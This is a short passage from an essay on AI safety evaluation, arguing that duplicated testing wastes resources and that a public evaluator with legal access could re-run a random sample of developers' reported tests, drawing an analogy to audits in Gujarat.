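Separate safeguards also repeat each other's work. If three evaluators each test a model for the same dangerous ability, they use time and computing power that could have gone to other tests. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated only a fifth of the readings, but auditors could not know which ones. A public evaluator could likewise repeat a random sample of the tests that AI developers report. It would need a legal right to access the models, since developers would have little reason to worry about re-checks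 they could refuse.
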